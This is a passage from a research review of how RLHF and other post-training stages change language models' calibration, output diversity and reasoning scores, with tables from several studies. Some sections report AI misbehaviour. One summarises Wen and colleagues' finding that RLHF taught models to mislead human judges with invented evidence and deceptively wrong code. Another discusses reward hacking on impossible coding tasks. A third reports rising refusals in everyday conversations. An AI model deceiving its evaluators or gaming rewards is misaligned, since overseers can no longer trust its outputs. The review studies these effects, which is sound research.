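Exam scores measure only whether the chosen answer is right, but the same report also found a clear change in the probabilities the model assigned to its answers. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. To check this, researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and plot the accuracy in each bin. For example, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that when GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 0.96 to its answers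 on US medical licensing exam questions, 93% of them were right, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar confidence.

OpenAI found that the GPT-4 base model was highly calibrated on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test spanning many academic subjects, and that post-training made its calibration significantly worse. Calibration can worsen while exam scores stay the same. Suppose a model answers questions with two options, assigns its top answer a probability of 70%, and is right 70% of the time. If training squares the odds, from 7:3 to 49:9, the model's confidence rises to 84%. Its top answers don't change, so its accuracy stays at 70% and it is now overconfident. The review *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes RLHF as skewing the distribution in this way, towards answers that were already likely.

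RLHF doesn't always worsen calibration. The effect depends on the starting model and the training recipe. In *SuperHF* (2023), RLHF applied directly to the base model LLaMA reduced the mean squared calibration error on MMLU from 0.0212 to 0.0162. Calibration worsened when RLHF started from an instruction-tuned model, but the resulting error of 0.0102 was still lower than plain LLaMA's.

Preference training also tends to make a model's answers more alike. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), the standard reference, found that RLHF reduced the variety of a model's output and described a trade-off between variety and generalisation to new inputs. Other training stages also contribute to the narrowing. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured diversity after each step of a controlled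 pipeline and found that SFT and reward-based training had different effects on the spread of next-token predictions and on the variety of whole answers.

Less variety in a model's answers doesn't necessarily hurt someone who asks a question once. It matters more when a test allows many attempts, because twenty nearly identical answers are little better than one. This is a problem for the largest recent comparison of base and tuned models in mathematics.

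### Eight pairs of models at twenty attempts

In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) compared each of eight base models, from Qwen3 0.6B to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, with its tuned version. They scored every model by pass@20 on tests including GSM8K, the harder Math-500, and MedCalc, which asks for clinical calculations such as a drug dose or a risk score. The table gives the tuned model's score minus the base model's, in percentage points, so a negative number means the base model did better.

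| Model pair | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, eight examples | Math-500 | MedCalc, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | −1.7 | +2.6 | +5.2 | −12.3 |
| SmolLM 3B | −14.5 | −3.2 | +11.6 | −22.6 |
| Llama3 3B | +5.2 | +7.4 | +30.6 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | −29.7 | +3.1 | 0.0 | +4.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | −30.7 | +1.2 | −0.8 | −9.9 |
| Llama3 70B | −32.7 | −3.9 | +3.6 | −6.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −26.7 | −1.3 | +3.4 | +2.8 |
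| Kimi K2 | −31.2 | −2.1 | −0.4 | −6.1 |

Something in the test evidently lowered the larger tuned models' scores in the first column, where the prompts contained no examples. The tuned Llama3 70B solved 58.2% of the GSM8K problems under that condition and its base model 90.8%, which looks like a severe alignment tax. But eight worked examples raised the tuned model's score to 91.5%, and so few examples could hardly have restored a lost ability to do school arithmetic. Without examples, the tuned Qwen3 0.6B also outscored the tuned Kimi K2, 84.8% to 67.6%, though Kimi K2 is more than a thousand times larger.

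The most likely causes are in the set-up. Munjal and colleagues required the tuned models to give their reasoning and answer in JSON, a structured data format. The base models wrote freely, and a small separate model picked out their final answers.

The sampling methods also differed, which matters a great deal for pass@20. For the base models, the researchers used chain-of-thought decoding, which takes the 20 most likely first tokens and continues each with the most likely text. This guarantees 20 different openings. For the tuned models, they drew 20 samples at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature controls randomness by raising each token's probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescaling. At 0.05 that is the twentieth power, so if the most likely token starts out twice as likely as the next, its odds become $2^{20}$ to 1, or about a million to one. The tuned models therefore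 gave close to the same answer 20 times, and their pass@20 was not much more than a pass@1. A model that solves a problem half the time would almost certainly succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts, but 20 copies of one attempt could all fail.

Munjal and colleagues say they wanted to see how base models do with stronger sampling, and they leave testing the same method on tuned models to later work. Their results support the claim that a large base model given 20 varied attempts can match or beat a tuned model given little more than one on these tests. They don't show that tuning damaged the model's reasoning.

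The MedCalc results are harder to explain by format alone. Base models led in six of the eight pairs without examples and in seven of the eight with one worked example. With the example, Kimi K2 scored 89.4% before tuning and 74.8% after. Guessing probably accounts for part of the lead, because clinical scores are often small whole numbers (the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score for stroke risk runs from 0 to 9), so 20 varied answers have a good chance of including the right one. Consistent with this, the base models did better in all eight pairs on the risk and diagnosis categories, while results on the laboratory calculations were mixed.

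The MedCalc tables also show signs of copying errors. The results for the SmolLM 3B and Llama3 3B base models agree to two decimal places in six of seven categories. The one-example results for the Qwen3 0.6B base model are identical to the no-example results for the Qwen3 8B base model in all seven. The largest gap on MedCalc, 33 points for Llama3 3B, was calculated from one of these doubtful rows.

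On Math-500, the comparison depends heavily on the grading program. The tuned Qwen3 14B trailed its base model by 10.8 points with the standard grader, but by 0.8 points with another program, Math-Verify. For Qwen3 8B, switching to Math-Verify eliminated a 12.4-point gap. These programs check whether two mathematical expressions are the same, and they make mistakes. Math-Verify rejected a correct answer of one-quarter because the model had used a different typesetting command for the fraction, and both programs rejected a bare "C" where the answer key had the letter in brackets.

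The table uses the Math-Verify scores, which show a simpler pattern. Tuning raised the scores of the three smallest models by 5 to 31 points and changed those of the larger models by less than 4 in either direction. The small models' gains are the most informative results in the study because the sampling was biased in favor of the base models. The Llama3 3B base model solved 33.6% of the problems in 20 varied attempts, while the tuned version solved 64.2% in 20 nearly identical ones. This is expansion at 20 attempts by Kim and colleagues' definitions, but it could turn out to be elicitation at a thousand. The gain could equally come from mathematics that the developers put into the tuning data.

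The authors also argue that tuned models reason in a brittle way, because these models did much worse on Math-Perturb Hard, a set of altered problems on which the original solution method fails. Kimi K2 scored 94.2% on Math-500 but 76.3% on Math-Perturb Hard. But the authors give results on the altered problems only for tuned models, so the base models' scores might fall just as far.

### What "tuned" includes

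A perfectly fair test of these pairs would still measure the combined effect of all the post-training stages, and Munjal and colleagues make no claim about which component caused the differences. The same problem applies to *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a forecasting study that compares base and tuned versions of Meta's models. The versions differ by RLHF, instruction tuning, safety filtering and training on formats, and Meta releases no checkpoints from the stages between. The study also had to test both versions by having them continue a series of numbers, because base models don't reliably follow a chat format or produce valid JSON.

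Comparing a base model with its tuned version gives only weak evidence about the effect of preference training, because the comparison combines the effects of every tuning stage. A small gap could hide a loss at one stage that cancels a gain at another, and a large gap could come from a stage other than preference training.

### Prompts that stand in for tuning

Another approach is to see how much of the tuned model's behaviour a prompt can bring out of the base model. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin and colleagues did this with a method called URIAL, which leaves the weights unchanged and gives the base model a fixed prompt containing general instructions and three example questions with well-written answers. On a set of ordinary user requests, an AI judge rated answers from strong base models with this prompt about as highly as those from the tuned versions. Lin and colleagues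 also compared base and tuned models token by token on the same text. The two agreed on most tokens and differed mostly in style, such as greetings, transitions and safety disclaimers.

URIAL is good evidence that a short prompt can make a base model answer in the style of an assistant. It is weaker evidence about hard problems, because a judge of everyday answers rewards clarity and tone. A base model can also share nearly every token with its tuned version and still differ at the step that determines whether a proof succeeds. For mathematics, Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that some base models needed far more than a short prompt to reach their best scores.

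Prompts can also close gaps that appear later in training, between instruction-tuned and reasoning models. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, compared the two kinds of model from the same developers on factual recall. When asked directly what medical codes stand for, DeepSeek V3 got 54.1% right and its reasoning counterpart R1 got 77.8%. When told to work down the hierarchy of codes first, from chapter to section to entry, V3 rose to 71.7% and R1 to 79.2%. With the same instruction, the later DeepSeek V3.1 went from 27 points behind its reasoning counterpart to one point ahead.

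So the instruction-tuned model already contained most of the missing facts but didn't routinely search for them. However, both models in each pair had been post-trained, so these results don't show what a base model would do. Zhang and colleagues point out that comparisons between released versions are observational and do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

### Predicting what people do

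In mathematics, base and tuned models are judged against the same correct answers, but when the task is to predict human behaviour, the answer people most approve of can differ from the most accurate one. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) uses this difference to study what tuning changes, comparing 120 pairs of base and aligned models from 23 families. "Aligned" models are those with any post-training beyond next-token prediction, typically SFT plus preference training.

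The models had to predict 10,050 decisions people had made in four kinds of multi-round game: bargaining over a sum of money, deciding whether to trust a seller's claims, negotiating a price, and two repeated games about cooperation and coordination. At each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and the history so far, and recorded the probability it assigned to each option, such as "accept" or "reject". The models didn't have to generate text, so this method avoids the sampling and grading problems of the mathematics tests. The researchers then measured the correlation between each model's probabilities and people's choices.

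| Task | Pairs in which the base model predicted better | Pairs in which the aligned model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, all rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion, all rounds | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation, all rounds | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in the repeated games. They still won about five to one when both kinds of model received plain text, and also when both received the chat format that only the aligned models had learned, so the difference in format doesn't explain the result.

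The result reversed in simpler settings, with aligned models predicting better in games played once and in choices between lotteries. They also led in the first round of the bargaining game, by 61 to 32, but lost by 82 to 4 from the second round on. In the one-shot games, the aligned models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. People's choices in those games also tended to follow the equilibrium (a correlation of 0.62), so moving towards it made the predictions more accurate. Over repeated rounds, people retaliate, bluff and build reputations, and moving towards textbook behaviour made the predictions worse.

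Shapira and colleagues take this as evidence that tuning gives models a normative bias, shifting them towards how people think one should act. The result fits the reweighting account, because raising the probability of approved behaviour lowers the probability of everything else. It also counts against the idea that tuning simply degraded the models, since a general loss of ability should have hurt them on one-shot games and lotteries too.

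The authors also say that the aligned models keep the relevant knowledge and only express it differently. Their prompts give some reason to doubt this. They tried ten wordings in the bargaining and negotiation games, including an instruction to predict what a human would do and another to play a selfish character, and base models won 96% of the comparisons. If the aligned models still have the knowledge, none of these wordings brought it out, so in practice they are less able to simulate a negotiation.

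The ratio of nearly ten to one also overstates the evidence somewhat. It counts wins regardless of their size, and the comparisons are not independent, because 97 of the 235 involve Qwen models. More than half of the possible comparisons were excluded, mostly because a model assigned too little probability to the permitted answers or because neither model predicted people well. The human players faced language models rather than other people. Still, the base models led in every family and their advantage grew with model size, so the direction of the result seems reliable. An average over all six tasks would have hidden this result, much as an average over 28 exams could hide real gains and losses in GPT-4.

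### Correlations across models

Another kind of evidence comes from comparing many models to see whether the ones people prefer are also the most capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) made this comparison while examining whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general capability. It combined each model's scores on a range of standard benchmarks into one capability score, a weighted sum chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, and correlated that score with various safety and alignment measures. Measures of human preference, such as ratings from blind comparisons of chatbots, correlated strongly with capability.

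This correlation between preference ratings and capability can't show that preference training makes models more capable. Suppose three models score 40%, 60% and 80% on a reasoning test, and preference training raises their preference ratings from 900, 1,000 and 1,100 to 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200 without changing their test scores. Preference and capability correlate perfectly across the three models both before and after training, even though the training had no effect on capability. The correlation would still be perfect if training had lowered every model's reasoning score by five points.

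Such a correlation shows that capable models tend to please people, and two things produce it without preference training. First, a model with more pretraining compute and better data gives better answers of every kind, and the companies that can afford this can also afford more preference data. Second, raters prefer correct answers when they can recognise them, so preference ratings partly measure capability.

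## Training experiments that isolate the preference stage

A developer can isolate the effect of RLHF by testing the model just before and just after that stage, and a few developers have published both sets of scores. Other researchers have trained two models side by side on different rewards. These comparisons are the most direct evidence available on whether RLHF changes reasoning, which improved in some experiments and got worse in others.

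### Two results from 2022

Ouyang and colleagues found that the RLHF used to train InstructGPT made GPT-3 worse on public tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing plausible continuations (HellaSwag), and translation from French to English. They first tried to fix this with a stronger KL penalty. In their 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising the coefficient from 0.02 to 2 did not eliminate the declines on SQuAD and DROP, and it greatly reduced reward.

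What worked better was to keep pretraining the model during RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues added a second term to the objective,

$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

which rewards the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text, and set its weight $\gamma$ to 27.8. This reduced the losses on all the tests and lifted HellaSwag above GPT-3's score, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. The KL penalty probably failed because it applies only to the model's answers to RLHF prompts. It does nothing directly to protect behaviour on other kinds of text, and it can't restore anything that SFT had already removed.

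In the same year, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, covered seven model sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. It reported average accuracy over seven standard tests, including MMLU and two sets of school science questions. RLHF lowered the scores of the small models, in some cases severely. It raised the scores of the 13-billion and 52-billion parameter models when the prompts contained no worked examples, and left them about the same when the prompts included examples.

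That last detail suggests that much of the large models' gain came from understanding what kind of answer was wanted, since a few examples gave the base model the same benefit. The comparison also didn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because Bai and colleagues compared plain base models with RLHF models that they had first trained to behave as though a long prompt of example conversations were always present.

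Both results predate models that write long chains of reasoning, and the tests mostly measured knowledge and reading comprehension. The results show that an alignment tax can depend on model size and details of the training recipe, but they cannot settle whether RLHF changes the reasoning of a current model.

### RLHF before mathematics and code

Wang and colleagues published much more relevant numbers for Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade because they tested their models after every training stage. They started from the open base models Qwen3 8B and 14B, applied SFT on reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1 models, then ran RLHF and the later stages in the order of the columns below.

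The table tracks the 8B model that always reasons before answering. LiveCodeBench v5 has 279 recent competitive-programming problems, AIME 2025 has 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. SWE-bench Verified tests repairs to real software. IFEval checks whether the model follows explicit instructions such as word limits. In ArenaHard, an AI judge compares answers to difficult user requests.

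| Test | SFT | RLHF | Instruction following | Mathematics | Code | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 59.6 | 70.3 | 69.0 | 71.2 | 74.3 | 74.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 72.3 | 80.2 | 81.8 | 81.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 64.2 | 67.3 | 65.2 | 63.8 | 67.7 | 66.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 30.2 | 33.3 | 32.4 | 32.5 | 33.3 | 38.5 |
| ArenaHard | 71.7 | 89.9 | 86.3 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 85.8 |
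| IFEval | 66.3 | 45.5 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.1 | 83.7 |

Surprisingly, RLHF supplied 10.7 of the 14.9 points that the model gained on LiveCodeBench over the whole pipeline, more than three times as much as the code stage did. Wang and colleagues had removed mathematics and competitive-programming prompts from the RLHF data, so this stage did not train the model on the kind of problem in the test. RLHF also raised the scores of their other two models, from 59.2 to 70.2 for an 8B model that can answer with or without reasoning and from 66.1 to 75.2 for the 14B model.

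The gains on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond are less certain. On AIME, 3.5 points is about one problem out of 30. The GPQA score also changed by 3.9 points during the code stage, and Wang and colleagues attribute such changes in subjects a stage doesn't target to ordinary variation between checkpoints and test runs. However, all three models gained about 3 points on GPQA after RLHF, which makes chance alone a less likely explanation. Scores on MMLU, which depends more on knowledge, changed by 0.3 points or less.

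This RLHF stage included some technical material. The reward model was trained on 82,000 preference pairs, of which about 36,000 came from HelpSteer3, a dataset that covers science, engineering, mathematics and code as well as general questions. It was therefore trained on people's judgements of technical answers, even though there were no mathematics prompts when it scored the language model's answers. Wang and colleagues also describe the filter in two ways, once as removing mathematics and competitive programming and once as leaving no code-related prompts.

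RLHF lowered the 8B model's IFEval score by 20.8 points. Wang and colleagues attribute this to prompts that resembled the test's and to a reward model whose scoring conflicted with strict instructions. A reward model may score a rich 400-word summary above a shorter one even when the user asked for no more than 300 words. On IFBench, another test of checkable instructions, the same model gained 0.7 points.

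The next stage recovered the IFEval loss with a reward that combined both goals. An answer that broke an instruction received zero, while one that followed the instructions received one point plus a bonus of up to one more, depending on the reward model's score. The IFEval score rose to 83.3, but the ArenaHard score fell by 3.6 points.

### How much of the gain is new ability

Wang and colleagues think RLHF helped because it made the reasoning less verbose and repetitive. Small and medium-sized models often reason for too long after SFT. On AIME, such models failed to finish 15 to 20% of their answers within 32,000 tokens. An unfinished answer counts as wrong even if the model was close to solving the problem.

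The set-up of the RLHF stage explains how a reward model that never saw the reasoning could shorten it. Normally, the reward model scored only the final answer, after the reasoning. If the model had not finished reasoning by the limit of 12,000 tokens, the reward model got the whole unfinished text instead, and usually gave it a low score because it had never trained on text like that. The training algorithm, called GRPO, then compared eight answers to the same prompt. It gave each answer $i$ a weight

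$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and made answers with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If seven finished answers each score 2 and one unfinished answer scores −5, the finished answers get weights of about 0.38 and the unfinished one gets −2.65. In a group like this, almost the only thing the model can learn is to finish in time.

So part of what the model learned in this RLHF stage had little to do with human preferences, and a plain penalty for running out of tokens might have taught it the same thing. Some of the effect is also likely to be redundant in a longer pipeline. The mathematics stage of Nemotron-Cascade also begins by compressing overlong reasoning, so whichever stage comes first will produce the easy gain. Wang and colleagues ran mathematics and code training before RLHF in an early study, and later found that mathematics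 training started from a higher level and needed fewer steps when it began with an RLHF model. That supports running RLHF first, but it doesn't show how much worse the final model would have been without RLHF.

Shorter reasoning could help explain the LiveCodeBench gain by letting the model finish more of its answers. The score is the share of answers the model finishes multiplied by its accuracy on those. If the SFT model finished 80% of its answers and got 74.5% of those right, it would score 59.6. Finishing 94% with the same accuracy would raise the score to about 70 without any improvement in programming ability.

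The 80% figure is hypothetical and may be too low. The tests allowed 64,000 tokens, twice the limit used for the AIME figure, so fewer answers should have been cut off. Wang and colleagues also report that average reasoning length fell sharply while accuracy rose on easy, medium and hard problems. Loops could spoil answers to easy problems as well as hard ones, so this pattern is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it.

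Under Kim and colleagues' definitions, a gain from finishing more answers would normally count as elicitation, since the SFT model could presumably have finished some of those problems on another attempt. The published scores can't confirm this because they are all single-attempt averages. Wang and colleagues generated eight answers to each LiveCodeBench problem, so the data for a first test, comparing pass@8 before and after RLHF, probably already exist. Nearly equal scores would suggest elicitation, while a much higher score after RLHF would suggest expansion at eight attempts. Either way, the LiveCodeBench gain is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that RLHF is orthogonal to capability, under which scores would not change.

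### When the reward model misjudges answers

The same project also shows that RLHF can easily harm reasoning. In early experiments, models scored about 2% lower on AIME 2025 when the RLHF data included mathematics prompts than when it did not. Wang and colleagues had worried that the reward model would judge mathematics less reliably than an automatic checker, and the drop is consistent with that concern.

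The size of the reward model also affected the results. In a separate comparison on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, RLHF with a 72-billion-parameter reward model produced AIME 2025 scores about 3% higher than RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter one. Code scores differed by less than 1%. The small reward model led to longer answers, while the large one kept answer lengths stable. The shorter reasoning therefore came from a particular combination of reward model, token limit and starting model, and is not a general consequence of RLHF.

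Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied RLHF when human judges can't reliably tell which answers are right. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, a different 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

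Wen and colleagues compared each model after SFT with the same model after subsequent RLHF with PPO. For reading comprehension, they tried two reward models, one trained on general chatbot preferences and the other on people's evaluations of answers and arguments for this kind of task. They hired 35 people to judge the reading answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The judges saw 250 questions per task, did not know which model had produced an answer, and earned more for correct judgements.

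| Task and reward | Change in approval by judges | Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

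The models' actual accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions the model missed. With the task-specific reward model, the judges ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a choice between two options, which is worse than chance.

Wen and colleagues also looked at how the trained models won approval. The reading model selected or invented supporting evidence and built consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the common errors that people look for. It also learned to write partly wrong programs that passed the judges' tests. In these experiments, RLHF improved the models' persuasiveness but not their problem-solving.

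The judges had only three minutes for a passage of 5,000 tokens, which is roughly 3,700 words and takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. They had ten minutes for each program. The time limits were the same before and after RLHF, so they don't explain the change. But they do limit the result to situations in which the judge can't check the work properly, which are the ones Wen and colleagues set out to study.

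The programming result is also weaker evidence about RLHF than it first seems. Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people tested each program with an average of 2.4 simple cases, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the judges' opinions, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation among the judges themselves. But it is an automatic check, so the programming experiment is RLVR with a weak verifier. The same failure could occur in any RLVR stage whose tests miss important errors.

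Nemotron-Cascade and the experiments of Wen and colleagues differ in reward quality, but also in the models used and how long they reason. Their results are still consistent with each other. RLHF raised accuracy when the reward model gave higher scores to better answers, or at least lower scores to unfinished ones, but accuracy stayed flat when the reward model favoured answers that only looked right. The reweighting formula predicts this because it raises the probability of whatever scores well.

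### RLHF after reasoning training

The clearest report of RLHF lowering reasoning in a recent pipeline is *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025), on a Korean model from NAVER Cloud. The HyperCLOVA X team trained the model with SFT, then RLVR, then a stage that taught it to respect limits on reasoning length, and finally RLHF. When RLHF followed RLVR, they saw a slight decline in the reasoning ability that RLVR had improved. They give no figure for the decline, but note that the developers of Qwen3 had seen a similar pattern.

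The team fixed the problem by combining the two kinds of training, so that each batch contained some tasks with verifiable rewards and some scored by the reward model. They say that this preserved the gains from both. A change that improved preference scores but made mathematics answers worse would then lose reward on the mathematics tasks in the same batch.

The order of the stages could explain why RLHF helped Nemotron-Cascade and hurt this model. A model that rambles after SFT can improve a lot under almost any reward that favours complete, coherent answers. After RLVR, the model has already been trained hard to give correct answers, so a new reward that favours other qualities can improve it less and harm it more. At a peak in a capability score, the gradient is zero, so small changes to the weights have almost no effect and larger ones lower the score. No real model is exactly at such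 a peak, but RLVR presumably brings it closer.

Other differences between the two recipes might matter just as much:

- NAVER's KL penalty measured distance from the SFT model, with a coefficient of 0.1. If this was the model from before RLVR, the penalty charged the model for every change that RLVR had made, including the useful ones. Some of the decline could then have come from the penalty and not from the preferences. Nemotron-Cascade's RLHF stage used no KL penalty.
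- NAVER's RLHF prompts included reasoning tasks, although its reward model had learned from non-reasoning data. Wang and colleagues had found that mathematics prompts in RLHF cost them accuracy, and removed them.

Nvidia's later work suggests that no single order of training stages is best for every model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) moves RLHF to fourth, after instruction following, a mixed RLVR stage, and distillation from several specialised checkpoints. The paper argues that the best order depends on the model's behaviour, and that better SFT data and harder training tasks had changed what its model needed. In the original *Nemotron-Cascade*, reversing RLHF and instruction following had given much worse results for the 8B model with two answering modes.

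The new RLHF stage was also much lighter, lasting about 30 steps instead of 800, or roughly 61,000 sampled answers instead of 820,000. The developers set the KL coefficient to 0.03 to protect other abilities, and their reward model was a large language model that reasoned about pairs of answers before scoring them. They report that RLHF improved ArenaHard scores without degrading performance elsewhere. ArenaHard includes hard coding and mathematics requests, but it measures which answer a judge prefers, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the answers are more often correct.

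The distillation stage suggests that the starting model matters as much as the order of training. The developers picked teachers by their scores on each kind of test, and for mathematics they chose the original SFT checkpoint, so the earlier reinforcement learning stages evidently hadn't produced one that scored higher. They explain that some RLVR training shortens the reasoning, which can hurt performance in mathematics. In the first Nemotron-Cascade, shorter reasoning had been the main explanation for RLHF's benefit. Shortening the reasoning helps a model that wastes tokens but can reduce the accuracy of one that uses them well.

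Some developers still put RLHF near the end of training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), another Nvidia model, goes through RLVR on many kinds of task at once, then a software engineering stage, then RLHF to improve instruction following, robustness and the quality of interaction. The only later stage is a short one that trains an auxiliary prediction component while the other weights stay frozen. Putting RLHF this late makes sense if the developer cares most about how the finished model interacts with users, but it doesn't imply that RLHF improves reasoning.

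An experiment could settle the role of order by training the same SFT model with the stages in each order, keeping the reward model, prompts, KL penalty and compute the same. The comparisons between these recipes change several of those factors at once, so the order of stages is a plausible but unproven explanation for the conflicting results.

### Changing 5% of the reinforcement learning data

In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI ran an experiment that avoids most of these problems by training two models in parallel instead of comparing stages (*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*). Both models started from the same model and used the same amount of compute. The baseline trained on OpenAI's standard mix of reinforcement learning data. For the other model, the researchers replaced 5% of that mix with conversations designed to reward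 beneficial behaviour.

A language model generated these conversations from descriptions of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. The conversations covered 12 subject areas, including health, law and engineering. One might involve staging a risky software update for a physical device or correcting an unsupported medical claim. Each conversation came with criteria for what a good response should do and avoid, and the reward depended on those criteria.

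Jagadeesh and colleagues mainly wanted to see whether good behaviour would generalise. The trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment and benefit, and significantly worse on three. They also checked whether the training reduced capability, and found higher scores on all four tests they report, including HMMT, a university-run mathematics competition for school students, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests realistic software engineering.

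| Test | Baseline | Beneficial-trait training | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5% | 76.2% | +4.7 (2.2 to 7.1) |
| HMMT | 66.2% | 71.0% | +4.8 (−1.1 to 10.7) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 23.4% | 30.5% | +7.1 (4.8 to 9.4) |
| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% | +1.2 (−3.5 to 5.9) |

The gains in science and software engineering are too large to dismiss as chance variation in the test results, but the mathematics gain and the small difference in instruction following could be chance. Jagadeesh and colleagues suitably claim only that they found no evidence of lost capability. They describe one main model on each side of the comparison, and two reinforcement learning runs can score differently even with the same data. Repeating both runs several times would show how much of the difference comes from the 5%.

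If the gains are real, a reduction in reward hacking might explain why conversations about fairness and caution would help a model repair software. Reward hacking is when a model finds ways to earn reward without doing the task. In a version of the experiment that used only health conversations, the model's score for avoiding reward hacking on a test with impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. A model that cheats less on its training tasks might learn more from them, and might attempt a proper repair where the baseline tries a shortcut. Jagadeesh and colleagues don't test this explanation for the capability gains.

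The experiment also tests RLHF only indirectly, because the reward came from written criteria for specific traits rather than from a model of which answers people prefer. A criterion can penalise a confident false claim that many raters would have liked, and that the judges in the study by Wen and colleagues failed to catch. The other 95% of the data continued to train the model in the standard way, much as NAVER's mixed batches did, so the result doesn't show what training on these criteria would do as a separate stage after reasoning training.

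As a control closer to ordinary preference training, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a third model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the traits. This model showed no significant improvement over the baseline on ten tests of alignment, health and mental health, while the trait-trained model improved on seven. The choice of reward therefore mattered more than the conversations for those tests. The capability results compare only the trait-trained model with the baseline, so they can't show whether the same is true of science and software engineering.

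The training did make the model less useful, because it refused more often. Refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations and from 13.2% to 23.9% in the alignment tests. Some of the increase in the alignment tests is appropriate because many of them contain harmful requests. The extra refusals in everyday conversations are closer to the "safety cost" that *Who Pays More for Safety?* separates from a loss of reasoning, since the same model at least matched the baseline on every capability test that Jagadeesh and colleagues reported.

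## Repeated-sampling tests of whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Single-attempt scores can't show whether a gain like Nemotron-Cascade's in programming is elicitation or expansion. Researchers have tried to settle that question for RLVR by repeated sampling. They run a model on each problem hundreds of times, both before and after reinforcement learning, and check whether the trained model solves any problem that the starting model never did.

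*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a small example of why the test needs so many attempts. After reinforcement learning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math solved 29 GSM8K problems that the base model had got wrong when always choosing the most likely next token. On an ordinary benchmark, these would count as newly solved. But when the researchers sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt.

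### Where the curves cross

Yue and colleagues ran the test on a much larger scale. For mathematics, they mostly used models that other teams had trained from base models with RLVR and no SFT. The base models were Qwen2.5 in three sizes, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K to AIME 2024. Yue and colleagues also tested models trained for programming and visual reasoning, most of which had started from instruction-tuned versions. Each trained model and its starting model got the same prompt, temperature and length limit, which avoids the unequal sampling that weakened Munjal and colleagues' comparison. The models got up to 128 attempts per problem on the larger mathematics benchmarks and up to 1,024 on the smaller ones.

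With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better, in some cases by nearly 30 points. The base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, a set of university-level quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The programming results were similar. On about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, though one of those 20 was a problem the starting model never solved.

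Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR helps a model find solutions it could already reach and reduces the range of problems it can solve. To see how this develops, they trained Qwen2.5 7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
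| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

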